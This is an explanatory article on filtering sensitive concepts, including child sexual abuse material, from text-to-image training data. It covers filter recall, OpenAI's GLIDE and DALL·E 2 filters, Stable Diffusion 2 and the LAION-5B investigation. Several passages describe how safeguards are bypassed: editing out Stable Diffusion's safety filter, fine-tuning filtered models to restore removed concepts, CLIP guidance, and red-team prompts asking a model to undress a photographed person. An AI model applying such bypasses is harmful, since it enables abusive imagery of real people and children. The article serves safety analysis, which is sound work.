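# Filtering sensitive concepts from image training data, and whether rare concepts are learned at all

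## How image generators learn from captioned images, and the argument from rarity

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion or DALL·E, is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the public web. These collections contain pornography, the faces of private people, the work of living artists and sometimes child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries. To keep a model from producing these kinds of images, a developer can remove them from the collection before training. Filtering billions of images is expensive, and every automatic method misses some. How much the missed images matter depends on how a model learns from its training images, and on whether it learns anything from a handful of them.

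### Training on captioned images

Image generators learn from images paired with text. On the web, this is usually "alt text", the short description that a page's author attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built an open training set from 2.9 billion raw pairs, more than 2.8 billion of which had alt text. Alt text is often too short or too vague to describe the picture well, so many developers have another AI model write better captions. The model in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) learned from about 3 billion images, and where an image had both kinds of caption, training used the machine-written one four times out of five.

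Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn to draw by learning to remove noise. A training step begins with an image from the collection. An autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and unpacks them again, shrinks the image to a small grid of numbers. The training program then mixes in random noise:

noisy grid = √a × image grid + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a lies between 1 (no noise) and 0 (only noise), and the program picks a new value each time. A denoising network receives the noisy grid, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. The program measures the squared error and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it. Some newer models predict a slightly different quantity, but the idea is the same.

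To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network guess the noise, subtracts part of the guess and repeats this dozens of times. The prompt steers each guess. To strengthen the prompt's effect, most systems compute one guess with it and one without, and exaggerate the difference. The network has to learn to guess without a prompt, so developers hide some captions during training. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) gives typical settings for a small model: 100,000 steps with 1,024 images each, drawn from about 36 million pairs, with one caption in ten left out. At these settings, training uses each image about three times on average, occasionally without its caption, so the network can learn something from an image even if the caption is useless.

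The network cannot take text as input, so a text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers. According to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), developers usually train only the denoising network from scratch and use a ready-made text encoder and autoencoder, which stay frozen (unchanged by training). *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also calls a separately trained text encoder the predominant design. Some models instead learn language from the image captions alone, including early systems such as DALL·E and GLIDE, and Halcyon, the model that Chandrasegaran and colleagues built.

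Developers train the encoder separately, possibly on a trillion words or more, so deleting images from the generator's collection removes none of that text. If a developer removes every picture of an accordion, the encoder still turns the word "accordion" into a meaningful set of numbers, probably close to those for "concertina" and "piano". The denoising network receives these numbers but has no pictures of accordions to associate with them.

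### Why filter the data at all

A developer can also refuse suspicious prompts, or run a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) over each finished picture and withhold the bad ones. NIST, the US standards institute, treats filtering training data, inputs and outputs as three separate safeguards in its guidance on sexual imagery made with AI. A developer can change the checks on prompts and outputs overnight, without retraining the model. But people get around these checks, and *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, describes text-to-image models as particularly vulnerable to prompts that disguise what the user wants. Data filtering is meant to produce a model that cannot draw such images at all. It has to happen before training, because retraining a finished model on cleaner data can cost too much to be practical.

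The case for filtering training data is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A closed-weight model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer's checks apply to every request, but an open-weight model's checks are a few lines of code on the user's own machine. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, point out that users of Stable Diffusion could turn off its safety filter by editing the code that runs the model. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) likewise names the easy removal of input and output classifiers as the main difficulty in making open-weight models safe. Editing the code doesn't undo the filtering of training data, so a user who wants the missing ability has to train it into the model first.

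A further reason to filter out CSAM is that developers are not allowed to keep it, regardless of what a model would learn from it. Even so, *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes that not all developers screen for it, and that many older models whose developers never did are still easy to obtain.

### Measuring a filter

A concept is anything an image can show, such as a named person, an art style, nudity or a child. Creţu and colleagues define it by a yes-or-no property, so every image either shows the concept or does not. Concept filtering means removing the images that show it.

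In a hypothetical collection of 1,000,000 images, 2,000 show an accordion. The prevalence of accordions, meaning the fraction of images that show one before filtering, is 0.2%. If a filter catches 1,800 of the 2,000, its recall, or true positive rate, is 90%. If it also removes 49,900 of the 998,000 images without an accordion, its false positive rate is 5%. After filtering, 948,300 images remain, and 200 of them show an accordion. Dividing this residual count by the new size of the collection gives the residual share, about 0.021%.

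Only one in 29 of the deleted images showed an accordion. That is normal when a concept is rare, because even a small error rate on the many harmless images produces a large number of wrongful deletions. A developer can nearly always catch more accordions by deleting more readily, but this also removes more harmless images. Aubin and colleagues accepted some wrongful deletions in exchange for fewer misses, removing an image if any one of several classifiers flagged it. The harmless images lost this way may have been useful, and losing them slightly raises the share of accordions in what remains, since the same 200 accordion images are left in a smaller collection.

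### Composition and memorisation

Composition is the combining of concepts that a model learned separately into a new kind of image, one absent from its training data. Kale and colleagues demonstrated it with harmless stand-ins. They trained diffusion models on pictures of people with blonde hair and pictures of people in eyeglasses, but none showing both, and the models could generate blondes in eyeglasses. The worry is that a model trained on ordinary images of children and on adult pornography could combine the two without having seen any CSAM. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of diffusion models on an artificial task, found that a model first memorised its training images and only later managed combinations increasingly different from them. Its success at a combination depended on its success at each concept, multiplied together. As a rough illustration,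 a model that gets each of two concepts right half the time would get both right a quarter of the time, and at 90% each it would reach 81%. Combinations can therefore appear quite suddenly, and weakness in one concept limits the whole combination.

Memorisation is the reproduction of a particular training image. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from imitation, in which a model given varied prompts produces new pictures of a recognisable person or in a recognisable style. Duplicates make memorisation more likely, and web collections contain many of them. Even after deleting images with identical addresses or nearly identical fingerprints, Aubin and colleagues found another 5.22 million near-copies in a pool of fewer than 120 million images. If 200 accordion images remain after filtering, they could therefore be 200 different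 photographs or one photograph posted on 200 websites. A model may learn little about accordions in general from the single photograph, yet it might reproduce it. A filter that misses one copy will probably miss most of the others too.

### The argument from rarity

Kale and colleagues list as an open problem whether removing, say, 99.9% of the images of a concept can keep a model from learning it. According to the argument from rarity, it can, under conditions that can be stated explicitly.

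Let N be the number of images in the collection, p the prevalence of the concept and r the recall of the filter. The filter leaves behind

residual count = N × p × (1 − r)

Suppose that there is a learning threshold T, a number of images below which a model does not acquire the concept. The filter then suffices as soon as the residual count is below T. Solving for r gives the recall a developer needs:

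r > 1 − T / (N × p)

If N × p is already below T, the right-hand side is negative, so even a recall of zero is enough and the concept needs no filter.

In the formula, whether the filter suffices depends heavily on the size of the collection. The false positive rate is not in the formula and affects only how many harmless images the filter removes. The figures below assume a threshold of 300 images, which is invented but of the same order of magnitude as the thresholds Verma and colleagues report for faces and art styles.

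| Images in the collection | Prevalence | Images showing the concept | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.2% | 2,000 | above 85% |
| 1 billion | 0.2% | 2 million | above 99.985% |
| 1 billion | 0.03% | 300,000 | above 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 100 | no filter needed |

The 90% filter from the accordion example is good enough for the small collection but falls far short in the large one, where it would leave 200,000 images. The 99.9% filter that Kale and colleagues ask about is enough only for concepts with fewer than 1,000 × T images, or 300,000 here. The argument therefore works best for concepts that are rare to begin with, such as a private person's face. For concepts as common as nudity or children, it requires a nearly perfect filter.

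Creţu and colleagues cautiously raise the same hope. They write that automated filters may never catch every image of a child but "may still remove enough images for direct misuse to become impossible", and they cite Verma and colleagues' work on thresholds. They use "direct misuse" to mean prompting a model without altering it.

To use the formula, a developer also needs values for p and r, which can only be estimated. The history of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of web images, and tests of programs that detect children in photographs show how accurate such estimates are in practice. OpenAI's early filters show how wrongful deletions can affect a model. Even with exact values for p and r, the argument would still depend on six premises.

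1. A threshold exists. A model might instead improve a little with every image, in which case T only marks the point where an observer begins to recognise the result. Verma and colleagues define their threshold as the smallest number of training images from which a model produces a recognisable version of the concept. They looked for it in the faces of celebrities and politicians and in art styles.

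2. The threshold is a count and not a share. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps shows the network a fixed number of images, and the fraction of those that contain the concept is the residual share. Doubling the collection with harmless pictures would then halve the network's encounters with the concept, though the residual count stays the same. If a share s is what matters, the recall needed is roughly 1 − s/p (leaving false positives aside), and the size of the collection drops out. That would be good news for developers with billions of images who can keep the share low, and bad news for anyone relying on a small absolute number. An experiment that trained one model on different shares of unsafe images bears on this.

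3. Images contribute about equally. Verma and colleagues assume so openly, because without the assumption a plain count means little. A filter's misses are unlikely to be a random sample, however. They will tend to be the awkward pictures, with the subject far away, half hidden or painted, and Creţu and colleagues suggest finding out which images of children actually contribute to the dangerous ability. If the awkward ones teach little, a filter does better than its recall implies. The tests of child detectors matter here as well as the work on faces and styles.

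4. Failure to answer a prompt means that the concept was not learned. The network might be able to draw the thing and merely lack a dependable link from the word to the picture, and then a different prompt, or some other way of steering the model, could bring it out. Researchers examined this possibility in small models trained on coloured shapes, where they controlled every image.

5. The model cannot compose the concept from others. If it can, the count of images showing the whole concept is the wrong number to put into the formula. That count may be zero, for which the formula demands no filter, while both ingredients are plentiful. The developer then has to push at least one ingredient below its own threshold, and ingredients tend to be common. For one that appears in 5% of a billion images, a threshold of 300 means a recall above 99.9994%. Two cases test what happens when developers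 go after an ingredient: GLIDE, for which OpenAI set out to remove images of people, and a set of models whose makers removed most images of children.

6. Nobody trains the model further. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of images, adds examples that the original filter never saw, so the residual count no longer describes what the model has learned from. With closed weights the developer decides who may do this. With open weights anyone can, and Kale and colleagues report that offenders already use point-and-click software for it on their own computers. The evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight model that its developer trained on filtered data, and again from the models trained without most images of children.

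## OpenAI's filters for GLIDE and DALL·E 2, and what developers filter today

### GLIDE, a public model trained without people

OpenAI finished GLIDE, one of the first text-to-image diffusion models, in 2021. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) report in *GLIDE* that human judges found its pictures more realistic than those of OpenAI's earlier DALL·E 87% of the time. The researchers expected such a model to make disinformation and deepfakes (faked pictures of real people) much easier to produce, so OpenAI did not release it. They trained a smaller model for the public, with 300 million parameters compared with the original's 3.5 billion, on a new collection of several hundred million web images. Before training, they tried to remove every picture of a person from this collection.

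The researchers tried to prevent deepfakes by removing the model's ability to draw people. A deepfake puts a person into a situation, so a model that cannot draw people cannot make one, however many situations it can draw.

To build the filter, the researchers labelled several thousand random images by hand as showing a person or not. They ran three crops of every image through CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches pictures with captions and turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its content. They then trained a small classifier to separate the two groups by these numbers, and shifted its cut-off until it missed fewer than 1% of the images with people. An early version used a coarser CLIP model and missed some people in dim light or behind obstacles. Switching to a finer-grained CLIP model fixed all the failures they had noticed.

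To filter violent pictures, OpenAI's researchers used CLIP to search the collection for words such as "weapon", labelled a few hundred results and trained a similar classifier. They then labelled the images it classified with the least confidence and retrained it, repeating this several times. The same kind of search found hardly any hate symbols, apparently because the sources had already removed them. The researchers instead used a search engine to collect images of swastikas and Confederate flags, and trained a classifier only on those two symbols, so others probably stayed in the data.

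To check the people filter, OpenAI's researchers ran it on 1,024 further images, looked through the ones it had passed as free of people and found nobody. This does not rule out a low rate of misses. If one in 500 passed images still showed a person, a sample of this size would contain no people at least one time in eight. Even if the filter missed only 1% of images with people, it would leave 600,000 of them in a collection of 300 million images where a fifth showed people. That is 2,000 times the illustrative threshold of 300 images used earlier.

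Yet the filtered model could not draw people. Nichol and colleagues wrote prompts designed to make it produce human figures, never got a recognisable one, and concluded that the filter's miss rate was low enough. Some pictures of people had presumably slipped through without teaching the model to draw them, so this is an early version of the argument from rarity. Nobody counted the pictures that remained, so it is hard to say why the model didn't learn from them. The filter may have done far better than its 1% target. If it did not, a few hundred thousand pictures were not enough, perhaps because most showed tiny or half-hidden figures, or because they made up too small a share of the collection for a small model to learn from. The second possibility would count against a fixed threshold of a few hundred images.

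GLIDE was also a favourable case for filtering because it had no pretrained text encoder. When the researchers deleted a picture of a person, they also removed its caption from the training data.

The researchers tested whether CLIP guidance could restore some of what the filter had removed. In this technique, CLIP scores how well the half-finished picture matches the prompt, and the program adjusts the picture at each step to raise the score. When they combined the filtered model with a public CLIP model trained on unfiltered data, it produced some recognisable facial expressions and some hateful imagery. The same CLIP model did about as well with another public diffusion model, trained on the research collection ImageNet, so releasing GLIDE gave users little they did not already have. Still, the test showed that a second model can supply part of what a filter removes.

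The filtered model could still do inpainting, which means filling in an erased part of an existing picture, and the user can supply a picture of anyone. It drew some harmless things, such as an "orange triangle" and a "recycling symbol", less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full dataset, although no filter had targeted either. Nichol and colleagues suspect that the smaller dataset caused this.

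### How OpenAI built the DALL·E 2 filter

DALL·E 2, which followed in 2022, can draw people. OpenAI removed two narrower categories, sexual content and graphic violence, from the model's hundreds of millions of training images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a post OpenAI published that year, describes the method. As with GLIDE's violence filter, staff began by writing a specification of each category, gathering a few hundred images that fitted it and a few hundred that did not, and training a classifier on them.

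A few hundred examples cannot cover the full range of sexual or violent images. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps select the images that people label next. It used one method to reduce false positives and another to reduce false negatives.

To avoid deleting harmless images, OpenAI set the classifier to flag almost anything suspicious and had people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, and the corrected labels taught the classifier not to flag similar ones. This also spared the labellers from looking at too much disturbing material. But it could not find the images the classifier missed, because people reviewed only the flagged ones.

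Finding the images that the classifier missed took more work. OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each with a different part of the labelled images held back, and noted which sexual or violent images the versions tended to pass as harmless when they had not trained on them. A program then searched the whole unlabelled collection for similar images, and people labelled the results. With enough computers, a round of training and searching took minutes. The method can find a kind of image that the classifier misses only if the labelled images already include at least one example of it.

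Finally, OpenAI ran the finished classifiers over the entire dataset, with the cut-off set to catch as many bad images as possible. It chose to lose good images rather than keep bad ones because teaching a model something new with more data later is much easier than making it forget something it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the deleted images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

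To test the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model "generally produced less explicit or graphic content" when prompted for it. OpenAI gives no figure for the reduction, and a reduction is a much weaker result than the complete absence of recognisable people from the public GLIDE model. The post also doesn't estimate how many sexual or violent images remained, so we can't tell whether the number was above or below any threshold for learning those concepts.

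In a separate step, OpenAI removed near-duplicate images, which amounted to almost a quarter of the dataset. Before this, it had tried 50,000 prompts from the training data and found a few hundred reproduced training images, all of which had close copies in the dataset. It found none when it tested a model trained on the deduplicated data, and human judges slightly preferred that model's pictures. Deduplication also helps a concept filter, because if the filter misses a picture that appears forty times, deduplication still leaves only one or two copies.

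### Fewer women, and how reweighting corrected it

The two test models also showed a side effect of filtering. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more images of men than of women, while the filtered model generated images of men almost exclusively.

OpenAI suspected two reasons why its filters removed more images of women than of men. Web collections may show women in sexualised contexts more often, so that even an accurate filter for sexual images would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, flagging harmless pictures of women too readily. To measure the combined effect, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%.

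The word "woman" became about 9% rarer relative to "man", which seems too small a change to make female chief executives nearly disappear. The filter may have removed a larger share of the pictures of businesswomen than of women in general. Guidance, which exaggerates a prompt's effect when a model generates an image, probably contributed too, since Nichol and colleagues had seen it amplify GLIDE's biases.

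OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving the images left after filtering different weights in training. In its example, a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. If each dog picture counts double, the model learns as if the two were still equally common.

Real images do not come sorted into cats and dogs, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a given image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Let P be the probability it gives to "unfiltered", when both are equally likely at the outset. The weight of the image is

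weight = P / (1 − P)

An image with P = 0.8 looks four times as typical of the unfiltered data as of the filtered data, so it gets a weight of 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak so that it would recognise broad types of image rather than the filters' exact rule for deleting them. A perfect classifier would give every surviving image the same weight, because each one occurs in both datasets, and the weighting would then have no effect.

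After OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, its pictures came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the biased prompts. In the weighted captions, the reductions of 14% and 6% became a 1% reduction and a 1% increase. The post doesn't make clear which of these is for "woman", but the gap nearly closed either way.

Reweighting gives the highest weights to images that resemble the deleted ones, and a sexual picture that the filter missed probably resembles them closely. At a weight of 4, fifty missed pictures would influence training about as much as two hundred unweighted ones. A developer who relies on the number of missed pictures being low would therefore have to add up their weights as well.

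### What developers say they remove in 2025 and 2026

Other developers adopted similar filters, including Stability AI for Stable Diffusion 2 later in 2022. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the 2024 paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, describes removing sexual images with NSFW detectors (classifiers for content that is "not safe for work"). It cites OpenAI's post for the claim that filtering "is effective at constraining undesirable capabilities". OpenAI's published evidence for that claim was the pair of GLIDE models.

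OpenAI now says less about its filters than it did in 2022. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, does not mention the filtering of training data. It covers the checks on prompts and pictures instead. To see what the model draws without those checks, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules. An automated grader judged 685 of them (22%) to be violations, and the checks would have caught 658 of those. The model could therefore still draw many forbidden images, whatever OpenAI had removed from the data. The 22% does not measure how well a filter for sexual images worked, because the prompts covered every category in OpenAI's policy.

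According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company uses classifiers to keep harmful or sensitive material, such as sexual images of minors, out of its training data, or at least to limit how much gets in. In OpenAI's tests of the broader safety system with one of the two new models, 89.1% of prompts for sexual images were blocked, 10.4% produced a harmless picture, and 0.52% produced an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. Some prompts are blocked before the model draws anything, so the figures don't show what it would have drawn. They do indicate how much OpenAI relies on the safety system's checks, which it can do because it keeps the model's weights closed. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the output of OpenAI's image tools at 4 billion pictures a week, all made on systems where the company can run such checks.

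OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) is more definite about child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It says the company detects and removes CSAM from its training data and reports confirmed cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. The post also describes two tools that OpenAI uses on user uploads, but doesn't say whether it uses them on training data. Hash matching compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of previously identified abuse images, so it finds only known material. A classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, estimates whether an unknown image is CSAM.

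Black Forest Labs, which makes the open-weight FLUX models, cannot rely on checks that users can delete. The company says in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it filters several categories of nude and pornographic material from its training data. It also filters known CSAM, working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down such images. The model card for one of the models, *FLUX.2 dev*, has nearly the same wording. Its reasons are that a user might draw out harmful content that was in the data, or combine lawful elements "into an unlawful composite image". The second risk, composition, explains why the company removes legal pornography as well as illegal images.

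Black Forest Labs needed more than filtering to suppress unwanted concepts in its FLUX.2 models, so it fine-tuned them several times after the main training. An outside firm, Cinder, attacked successive versions with prompts and uploaded photographs. The fine-tuning cut the number of successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, which had presumably already been trained on filtered data. In some attacks, Cinder asked the model to undress a person in an uploaded photograph. The user supplies the likeness in such cases, so the model doesn't need to have seen pictures of that person in training.

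The company also reports that its finished models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models. It published no comparison with an unfiltered version of its own model, so readers cannot tell how much of this difference comes from the data filter. It did not test whether users could undo the protections by fine-tuning, although it expects that to be harder than with other models.

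The developer of the HiDream models describes its safety filter in one sentence in each of two papers. *HiDream-I1* (2025) mentions an NSFW classifier from LAION, the organisation behind several large public image collections, and *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) mentions a pretrained NSFW classifier. Neither sentence gives a cut-off or the number of images removed.

### The missing numbers

These documents list categories and, in some cases, tools. They don't report the training-data filter's recall or how many sensitive images remain after filtering, and a reader would need both figures to apply the argument from rarity.

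European law does not force developers to publish their filters either. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the European Commission's form requires only a general description of how they remove illegal content, not details of internal practices. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for FLUX 3, whose training data included more than a billion images, Black Forest Labs writes that it follows applicable laws and best practices for removing such content "by way of preprocessing, deduplication and filtering". The company's *Training Data Disclosure*, revised in June 2026, is similarly general.

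A filter with 99% recall misses 100 times as many images of a concept as one with 99.99% recall, but a developer could describe both in the same words.

The makers of the public dataset MONET disclose more than most companies. Aubin and colleagues report that a safety review removed 1.29 million of their LAION images, and that a set of NSFW classifiers, two open-source and one their own, removed another 1.19 million. Together these made up 2.1% of the pool. They then took a small set of known NSFW images, inspected the 100 most similar images left in the dataset and found nothing harmful. OpenAI searched for blind spots in a similar way in 2022, and both searches can only find leftover images that resemble the examples. The removal counts also don't measure recall, the share of harmful images that the filters caught, so the number still in the dataset is unknown.

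The closest thing to a published recall came in November 2026, when OpenAI released a classifier for previously unknown CSAM and its test results. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They know of no other developer of such classifiers that publishes comparable figures. Nothing in the results indicates that OpenAI uses this classifier to filter training data, and a developer who did could choose a stricter cut-off, which would also wrongly delete more images. At the reported rates, it would miss 2.5 to 4 times as large a share of the abuse images of Black children as of the other groups. A single average recall would hide this difference, and a model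 might cross a learning threshold for one group of children but not for another.

There is no known example of a developer citing a learning threshold as a reason to filter less. OpenAI loosened its filters for DALL·E 3 for other reasons. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, less selective filters gave the company more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, which arose because the stricter filters had disproportionately removed images of women.

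## LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 2: cleaning a public dataset of billions of images

The companies described so far keep their training images private, so outsiders cannot count what the filters missed. LAION, a German non-profit, published its largest collection, LAION-5B, in 2022, and Stability AI used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Because the collection was public, David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, was able to search it in 2023. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known CSAM images, and LAION took the whole collection offline.

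### How LAION collected the images

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They downloaded images that had alt text and discarded tiny files and captions of fewer than five characters. They then used CLIP to score how well each caption fitted its image. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors CLIP produces for the image and the caption. They dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images. Of the 5.85 billion that remained, 2.32 billion had English captions, 2.26 billion had captions in other languages, and 1.27 billion had text in no recognisable language.

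The CLIP score measures only how well a caption matches its image, so a pornographic photograph with an accurate caption passes the filter as easily as any other accurately captioned image. The accurate caption also makes the photograph more useful for training.

LAION distributed the dataset as a list of web addresses with captions and scores, without the images. Anyone who wants to train a model downloads the images from the original sites, so there is no central copy to clean. Two people who download the dataset a year apart get somewhat different images, because some of the links stop working in between.

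### The "not safe for work" score

Schuhmann and colleagues tried to delete illegal images but kept legal pornography so that safety researchers could study it and each user could decide whether to include it. They gave every image a score from 0 to 1, called p_unsafe, which estimates the probability that the image is sexual.

The LAION-5B team collected training examples for the detector by searching an older LAION collection for images that CLIP scored as similar to certain keywords, then adding pictures from two art collections. This produced about 682,000 images in five categories: neutral pictures, drawings, pornography, pornographic drawings and "sexy" pictures. The last three counted as unsafe. The first detector caught 96.45% of the unsafe images in a hand-checked test set and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. The team then replaced it with a small network that takes as input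 the numbers CLIP computes from an image, rather than the image itself. This second detector produced the published scores, but the paper doesn't report the same error rates for it.

According to the published scores, 3% of LAION-5B is unsafe. The first detector's error rates clearly don't apply here, since a detector with those rates would have flagged nearly 8% of the harmless images alone. If 3% is about the true prevalence, the English part would contain about 70 million sexual images. A filter with 99% recall would leave 700,000 of them, and getting below the illustrative threshold of 300 would require recall above 99.9995%.

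Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that in LAION's search tool the tags "filter out almost all the unsafe results", which gave them confidence that models trained on the data would not be unexpectedly unsafe. But elsewhere in the same paper they warned against relying on the tags to create a truly safe dataset.

### Stable Diffusion 2

The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad cross-section of LAION-5B that included sexual images. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed images with a p_unsafe score above 0.1, a cut-off it called "conservative" in its documentation. This deleted even images to which the detector gave an 85% probability of being harmless. LAION later used a cut-off of 0.45 to remove most sexual images, which took out 3% of the dataset, so a cut-off of 0.1 must remove more.

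Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, defended the filter by pointing to a model's ability to combine concepts. The Decoder reported him as saying that no critic could explain why it would make sense to release a model trained on both sexual content and images of children. Stability AI removed the sexual images, while Creţu and colleagues studied removing the images of children instead.

Many users were unhappy with the new version, which, according to Fortune (2022), made it harder to generate celebrities and sexual images. Users also found that adding an artist's name to a prompt no longer had its usual effect, and some suspected that Stability AI had removed the artists' work. The Decoder reports that the company had not singled out artists for removal. Version 2.0 used a new text encoder, trained by LAION, which may have represented artists' names differently. The new encoder also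 makes it hard to tell how much of the drop in sexual images was due to the filter.

Stability AI released version 2.1 in December, with less restrictive filtering of the training data, according to its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The company credits the version 2.0 dataset with improving pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, which mostly do not include people. A cut-off as low as 0.1 probably also removed many ordinary photographs of people, especially those showing some bare skin.

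Stability AI's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, the documentation for the new version, reports that the company trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps on data filtered at 0.1, and then for 155,000 steps with the cut-off at 0.98. The higher cut-off removes only images that the detector rates as almost certainly sexual, so everything that scored between 0.1 and 0.98 is back in the data.

Thiel's investigation found that other versions of Stable Diffusion still had some ability to produce explicit images, although version 1.5 was the worst. This is unsurprising for version 2.1, given its looser cut-off. It would be more informative for 2.0, but without a count of the sexual images that got past the filter, we can't tell whether there is a learning threshold. The evidence shows only that a strict filter on a public dataset made explicit images harder to generate, and that users noticed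 at once.

Mostaque also told critics that they could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves. Schuhmann and colleagues had already fine-tuned GLIDE, which OpenAI had trained without pictures of people, on LAION images so that it could draw people. They started with a single consumer graphics card and later used eight professional ones to train the model on about 25 million image-text pairs, and they considered the fine-tuning a success.

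### How hash matching works

Searching a dataset for CSAM is illegal for most people, and nobody wants researchers to look through it. Investigators therefore compare digital fingerprints, called hashes, of the dataset's images with lists of hashes that child-protection organisations keep for images their analysts have already identified as CSAM.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, is computed from the exact contents of a file. Identical files have the same hash, but resizing a picture or saving it again at a different quality changes the hash completely. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, is computed from how the picture looks, so a slightly altered copy gets a similar hash. The user sets how close two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

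Neither kind can match a photograph of abuse that no analyst has recorded. To find new material, investigators need a classifier or a human reviewer, and classifiers make more mistakes.

### The Stanford search

According to Fortune (2023), the investigation began after a fellow researcher saw suspicious keywords in the captions of a public dataset. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said that a first sample produced no matches but led his team to work out how to search LAION-5B properly.

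Thiel's team couldn't check all 5.85 billion addresses, because PhotoDNA's online service accepted about five queries a second by default and the full set would have taken about 37 years. They started with the images that LAION's own detector rated most likely to be sexual, and sent the addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched and compared the pictures. The researchers did not download or view them. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose analysts may legally look at such images and could remove false matches.

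For each confirmed match, the team then used CLIP's numbers to find the images in the dataset closest to it in content, and sent those to PhotoDNA. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the counts for one segment of the multilingual part. Starting from 27 matches, the team found 2,773 similar images, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of these, about one in 22. The 88 were copies of only 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

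The team used two other methods to find material that PhotoDNA could not. It ran Thorn's classifier on images that had produced no match to look for new abuse material, and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P. It also compared exact hashes supplied by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) with hashes already stored in the dataset's metadata. This worked even for images that were no longer online, but only if the files were identical to ones on NCMEC's list.

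The team found 3,226 suspected abuse images, as 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was certainly higher. About 30% of the addresses the team checked were dead, and abuse images probably disappear faster than others, so people who had downloaded the dataset earlier would have received more. Thiel guessed that the total could be two to five times what the team found.

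The 3,226 suspected images are more than ten times the illustrative threshold of 300, but only about one image in 1.8 million. The argument that they are too rare for a model to learn the concept might hold if the learning threshold is a share of the dataset, but not if it is a count.

LAION had tried to prevent this with a filter that used CLIP to compare each image with a set of keywords. Thiel thought some of the keywords were badly chosen. One was "underaged", which people who publish such images are unlikely to use in a caption. It also describes a legal category that an image model doesn't really represent. He told Hendrix that, with help from a child-protection organisation, LAION could have removed all the known images during collection.

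### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. In its account of the clean-up, LAION (2024) complains that the removal was delayed because LAION learned of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

Removing child abuse images from a public dataset turned out to be harder than finding them. If LAION had simply deleted the links to them and published the rest, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions to get a list of the deleted links. Thiel says he had expected removing the images to be enough until he saw this problem.

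LAION hid the links to suspected abuse by deleting many other entries along with them. It released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 in two versions. The first removes the identified links and about 65 million other entries that had a p_unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the caption. The second also removes images scoring above 0.45, for a total of about 176 million. Someone who compares the original dataset with the first version gets about 65 million links, of which only about one in 29,000 is suspect. Wrongly deleted images are normally a drawback of filtering, but here they make the suspect links harder to find. The owner of an old copy can also delete the same entries without learning which ones led to abuse.

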